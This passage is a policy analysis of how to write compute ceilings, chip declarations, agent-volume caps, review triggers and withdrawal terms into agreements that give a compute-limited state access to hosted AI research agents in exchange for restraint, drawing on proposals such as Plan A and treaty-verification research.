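The table applies to China as a whole. A single lab with government support could double its compute in weeks by taking chips from other users, and a small state could do the same with one rental contract. For either of them, the shortage would end as soon as someone with spare chips decided to supply them.

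## How to write the compute limit into an access agreement

If generous access is safe only while the recipient has few chips, the agreement has to either keep the recipient short of chips or change the access when the shortage ends. Published proposals for trading AI benefits for restraint differ widely in how they treat the shortage.

### What existing proposals assume

The idea of offering access to AI in return for accepting rules predates useful research agents. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would offer its safe technology to countries that accept common rules, such as limits on military AI. The proposal assumes scarcity, since one reason for it is that many societies lack the resources to build advanced AI themselves.

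*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) lists three things a leading state could share: money, access to AI systems, and resources such as compute. The state could make any of these conditional on compliance with safety protocols. But compute and access each make the other more valuable, so a package can be very generous even if each item in it looks moderate.

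The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and usually called Plan A, is the proposal that depends most openly on scarcity. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the US and China would trace an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centers that both can audit. Other countries would follow the same rules in exchange for data centers on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. The plan's safety depends on a cheater being unable to do much with the untraced 1.5%. The project estimates that a secret program would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a commenter defending the plan estimates that such a program would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading labs had before the deal.

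*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also relies on scarce compute. Under its Secure Chips Agreement, only states with certified AI regulation could import advanced chips, and US adversaries would remain unable to compete at the frontier. That agreement rewards restraint with chips, while an access-for-restraint agreement offers models and withholds chips, so it needs its own terms.

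### A ceiling on experiment compute

A compute ceiling stops later chip purchases from multiplying the agents' effect, but no ceiling a recipient would accept can cancel that effect. The table uses the lab with a tenfold compute shortage and the agents assumed in the central estimate (m = 2.6, e = 1.5, ρ = −0.2).

| Experiment compute, relative to the day of signing | Research output with agents, relative to none |
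|---|---|
| 0.31 times | 1.0 |
| Half | 1.3 |
| The same | 1.9 |
| Double | 2.8 |
| Four times | 3.9 |

The ceiling would have to cut the lab's experiment compute by 69% to hold the lab to its old pace. The cut would be 57% if ρ is −0.4 and 83% if ρ is 0, with m adjusted to fit Anthropic's record in each case. Few labs would sign an agreement that required such a large cut. If the provider can't accept any speedup, it should exclude AI research from the access. If it can accept a pace of 1.9, a ceiling at the current compute level keeps the pace from rising to 2.8.

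The ceiling has to account for chips that become free when hospitals and offices switch to the provider's model. Otherwise, the lab can use those chips for experiments without buying anything. A limit on the country's total chips would cover this and is easier to check, but it would also restrict universities and companies that train models for weather or medicine. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) combines limits on AI development with restrictions on some research, but exempts safe, specialized uses such as self-driving cars. Any such exemption weakens the limit, because a cluster that trains driving software can usually train a language model too.

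Better algorithms also weaken the ceiling over time. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on training compute doesn't pause AI, because data and algorithms keep improving. In the earlier three-year example with compounding gains, the lab could run 15 times as many experiments on the same chips by the end. To allow for this, the agreement could lower the ceiling on a schedule, with the surplus chips going to customers.

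### Declarations of chips and their use

The recipient would declare its data centers, the chips in each, and how it divides their time among customers, final training, experiments and its own agents. This makes it harder to move chips quietly from customers to research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend that governments set up confidential reporting of how companies distribute their compute. Confidential reporting would also suit an access agreement, because the figures are commercially sensitive. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that rival states tell each other where their major data centers are and what their unreleased models can do. A recipient may well insist on reciprocity, since a one-sided declaration would give a rival the locations of its data centers.

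Inspectors can count chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests they also use suppliers' records, security cameras, and satellite images that might reveal hidden sites. Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Power draw may distinguish training from serving customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes re-running part of the declared work to see whether the results match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record a short digital fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a data center. If inspectors later have doubts, the operator must show that its declared work would have produced that traffic.

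These methods can confirm that a lab did the work it declared, but not what the work was for. A lab that runs a model on thousands of tasks may be serving a customer or testing new scaffolding. The simplest rule would count all computing as experiments unless the recipient can show that it served an outside customer or belonged to a declared final training run. Legitimate users would then have to prove how they used their computing, and a hospital may have to let inspectors examine systems that hold patients' data.

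A chip count accurate enough for Plan A, between superpowers, could still miss enough chips to defeat a limit on a single lab. If 1.5% of China's estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents stayed hidden, that would be 42,000, about five times as many as MiniMax's research budget could rent.

An exemption for small clusters causes a similar problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that labs may learn to combine many small clusters in one large training run. The danger is smaller for ordinary electronics. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble in secret.

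### Limits on hosted agents

A cap on the number of agents, or on how much they write, limits m, the labor multiplier. This cap is the easiest term to check because the provider already counts both.

But a cap on volume does little to limit increases in e, the research a lab gets from each chip. An agent might spot a design flaw in a planned experiment within a few minutes and save the lab a week of chip time. If agents raised e to 1.5 and added no labor, the example lab's research would still be 1.2 times as fast. To prevent that, the provider would have to refuse questions about designing AI experiments, and students in machine-learning classes ask many of the same questions.

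The agreement also has to cap each customer's use separately. A national total large enough for a country's hospitals and software firms would leave plenty for one lab, since a lab with 200 researchers might use about $30 million worth of agents a year. With separate caps, an ordinary software company could hit its limit because its work looks much like a lab's engineering.

The defender of Plan A expects monitoring to make it very hard for a secret project to use hosted expert-level AIs for AI research. That's more plausible under Plan A, where nearly all AI chips are in audited data centers, than under a single access agreement, where a recipient can go elsewhere to do the work that would reveal the project.

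### No experiments on the provider's chips

The compute limit prevents access to the agents' labor from becoming a transfer of compute. The provider can enforce it on its own machines by refusing training jobs, keeping AI chips out of the small computers it gives to agents, and turning off fine-tuning.

Some legitimate users need fine-tuning, such as a health service that wants a model trained on its own terminology. The provider could run approved fine-tuning jobs itself and count their compute toward the recipient's ceiling.

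If the provider is a state, the term has to cover every cloud company under its jurisdiction, or the recipient can rent chips from one that isn't covered. *Article VI*, part of a draft treaty, is more permissive and would still let outsiders rent chips in member countries, but under international monitoring. Even a strict ban on renting chips would leave a gap, because some experiments consist entirely of ordinary requests to the provider's model.

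### When to assess again

A fixed review date is easy to verify, and Finke recommends starting with one. None of the treaties Finke surveyed, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, lists conditions that would end the whole treaty. Finke proposes that the parties limit AI for a fixed period while a new organization works out what would make it safe to relax the limits.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows why the date shouldn't be far off. Gan models a leader and a follower who is six months behind. Both pause, but either could secretly resume. At first the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. Because both keep adding compute during the pause, that falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The leader then has less time to notice and respond, so deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring. In Gan's main example,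 after month 18.9 the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth.

Research agents would shorten that period. Research capacity in the model doubles every year, so agents that make the follower's research 1.9 times as fast have the effect of 11 months of growth. Cooperation would then stop being worthwhile at about month 8. That is close to a worst case, because a follower that used hosted agents for a secret project would risk exposing it to the provider. Gan assumed the payoffs instead of estimating them. But the model still supports capping compute, because the follower's catch-up time shrinks only as its research capacity grows.

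A review date also isn't enough, because a recipient's compute can jump between reviews. A 25% rise in compute would lift the example lab's research pace from 1.9 to 2.2, which seems a reasonable point for a new assessment. China as a whole would see a 25% rise in about five months in the middle scenario for its chip supply, and a small state could get one from a single contract to rent compute.

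The parties need to know how quickly the terms can change once an assessment finds a problem. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months. That is too slow if the recipient rents its chips, since it can add compute without building a data center. A hospital that has built its records system around the provider's model needs more than four months. It makes sense to let a review change access for research within days, but access for public services only after a long notice period.

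As an alternative to withdrawal, an access agreement could let the recipient keep its agents if it moves some chips from experiments to serving customers. Similarly, the Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed in August 2026 that when automated AI research crosses a risk threshold, companies should get incentives to move resources into areas such as running existing models and building applications.

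Triggers can fail too. A recipient can hold its growth at 24% to stay just below the trigger, or save its best experiments until a limit expires. Finke raises a similar concern about AI companies that expect a limit to lapse.

### What withdrawal can and can't undo

A government order can end hosted access within days. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday in June 2026 and that it was offline by Friday. The US had ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and disabled both models for everyone (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (on the order, see Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The government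 lifted the restrictions on June 30, after about two and a half weeks (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

When a provider withdraws its hosted agents, the recipient loses their labor the same day but keeps the algorithms the agents helped find, the code they wrote, any model it trained on their answers, and whatever its staff learned about running experiments. In the three-year example, these kept the lab a year ahead. Withdrawing access can stop that lead from growing, but the provider can't take back the lead the lab already has.

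Withdrawing access would also hurt different users as time passes. Early in the agreement, a lab has a lot to lose because most of the research gain is still to come. Two years later, it has much of that gain, while hospitals and schools have come to depend on the service. Withdrawal would then mostly hurt people who had nothing to do with the violation, and the recipient may doubt that the provider would go through with it. In Gan's model, a threat deters only if carrying it out is better for the threatening side than waiting. Separate terms for research and public services help here as well, because they make the threat more credible by letting the provider cut off one lab without cutting off hospitals and schools.

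### Agreed caps and export controls

An agreed compute cap can cover chips that export controls miss, such as those a recipient makes at home or moves from its own customers. It can also give the provider a right to inspect what the recipient already has, which export controls do not. The two sides can raise the cap if the risk falls. A provider could rely on export controls instead, since they need no consent and are already in force, but they cover only chips that cross a border.

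Under export controls alone, access to agents increases the reward for smuggling chips, because agents make each chip more valuable, and a recipient that gets away with it keeps both the chips and the agents. An agreed cap gives the recipient a reason not to smuggle, because it could lose access if it is caught with illicit chips. This deters smuggling only as well as inspections detect it, and it has little effect on a recipient that doesn't much value access.

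A provider would probably want both an access agreement and export controls, with the controls as a fallback if the agreement collapses. This is hard to negotiate, because the provider is offering cooperation while threatening restrictions. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accept this tension. They expect China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and want the US to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, argues that safety talks should stay separate from the rest of the economic contest. An access-for-restraint agreement can't fully meet that standard, because it trades technology for safety.

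US policy in June 2026 briefly combined strict limits on model access with weak limits on chips, which is the least useful combination of the two. *Emergency Pod* features the complaint that Canadians couldn't use the American models while chips could still go to China through loopholes. If scarce chips make model access safe, a provider should worry about the loopholes first.

### The recipient's side

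A government that accepts a permanent compute limit gives up the chance to build its own frontier AI and depends on a supplier that can change its mind in three days. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) describes middle powers choosing between sovereign AI efforts and ready-made American technology "with all its strings attached". Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to pressure weaker ones. Thorbecke reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster called safety talks a possible new attempt to contain the country's technological rise.

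Making access conditional also faces a moral objection. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, whoever invented it. One of their examples is a family of surgeons in London who kept obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations while women and babies died in difficult births. On this view, a patient shouldn't lose a useful medical tool because a ministry refused an inspection. But a claim to benefit from a technology doesn't include a claim to use it to develop the next version, so the argument supports unconditional access for hospitals more than for AI labs.

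The lab can use the provider's formula to judge whether access is worth what it must give up. If the example lab has no agents of its own, access is worth as much to it as quadrupling its experiment compute. If an open-weight model already doubles its labor and the provider's agents would quadruple it, access is worth only about 76% more compute. If σ were as low as 0.5, access would be worth just 13% more compute, even to a lab with no agents. The provider's best argument for offering generous terms is that agents barely help a lab with few chips, but the lab can use the same argument to refuse to give up chips in return.

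The agreement may rule out even that gain, since its purpose is to restrain the recipient's AI development. The agreement is much more useful to a country that mainly wants good software for its clinics, schools and companies than to one that wants to build frontier models.

Recipients also have alternatives, and each credible one increases what they can demand in return for accepting a compute limit. Stan (2026) reported in *China pitches free AI for the developing world* that in June 2026 China offered free AI to developing countries while the G7 discussed "trusted partner" access to American models. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could pool enough compute to build frontier models within a few years, though keeping up would probably take much more investment.

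A provider could make the ceiling easier to accept by limiting its own development. Under Plan A, the US and China raise a shared limit on capabilities at the same rate, and the plan's authors think China might agree because it is currently losing the race. A ceiling on the recipient alone does not tie the two parties' progress together. They could instead fix the recipient's compute as a share of the provider's, but leading labs' compute spending is growing three- to fourfold a year, so the recipient's allowance would grow rapidly unless the provider slowed down too. A provider unwilling to slow down can still offer an expiry date, guaranteed notice for public services, and audited data centers on the recipient's territory.

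### Warning signs

The thresholds below are judgment calls for a recipient with a roughly tenfold shortage of compute. The parties should agree on them before signing, because afterwards each will have a reason to dispute what counts as a breach.

| Warning sign | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in usable compute, including rented chips | 25% since the last assessment | Recalculate the uplift and freeze the lab's agent volume until that is done |
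| Undeclared data center | 750 H100-equivalents, the US limit for remote use | Inspect within 30 days and suspend research agents if the recipient refuses |
| Chips leaving customer service | Customers' share of chip time falls by 5 percentage points, or a major service stops taking new users for a month | Require a new declaration and re-run a sample of the declared work |
| Heavy use of research agents | $600 a day per researcher, OpenAI's median in August 2026 | Review what the agents are doing and hold their volume steady |
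| Much better agents | A new model leads half of the provider's research work, up from 26% in August 2026 | Reassess before offering it for research |
| Compounding gains | The compute needed for the same training result still halves each year in year three | Lower the experiment ceiling and move the surplus chips to customers |
| Approaching danger | Tests suggest the recipient is within six months of a dangerous ability | Suspend research agents, keep public services running and start preparing defenses |
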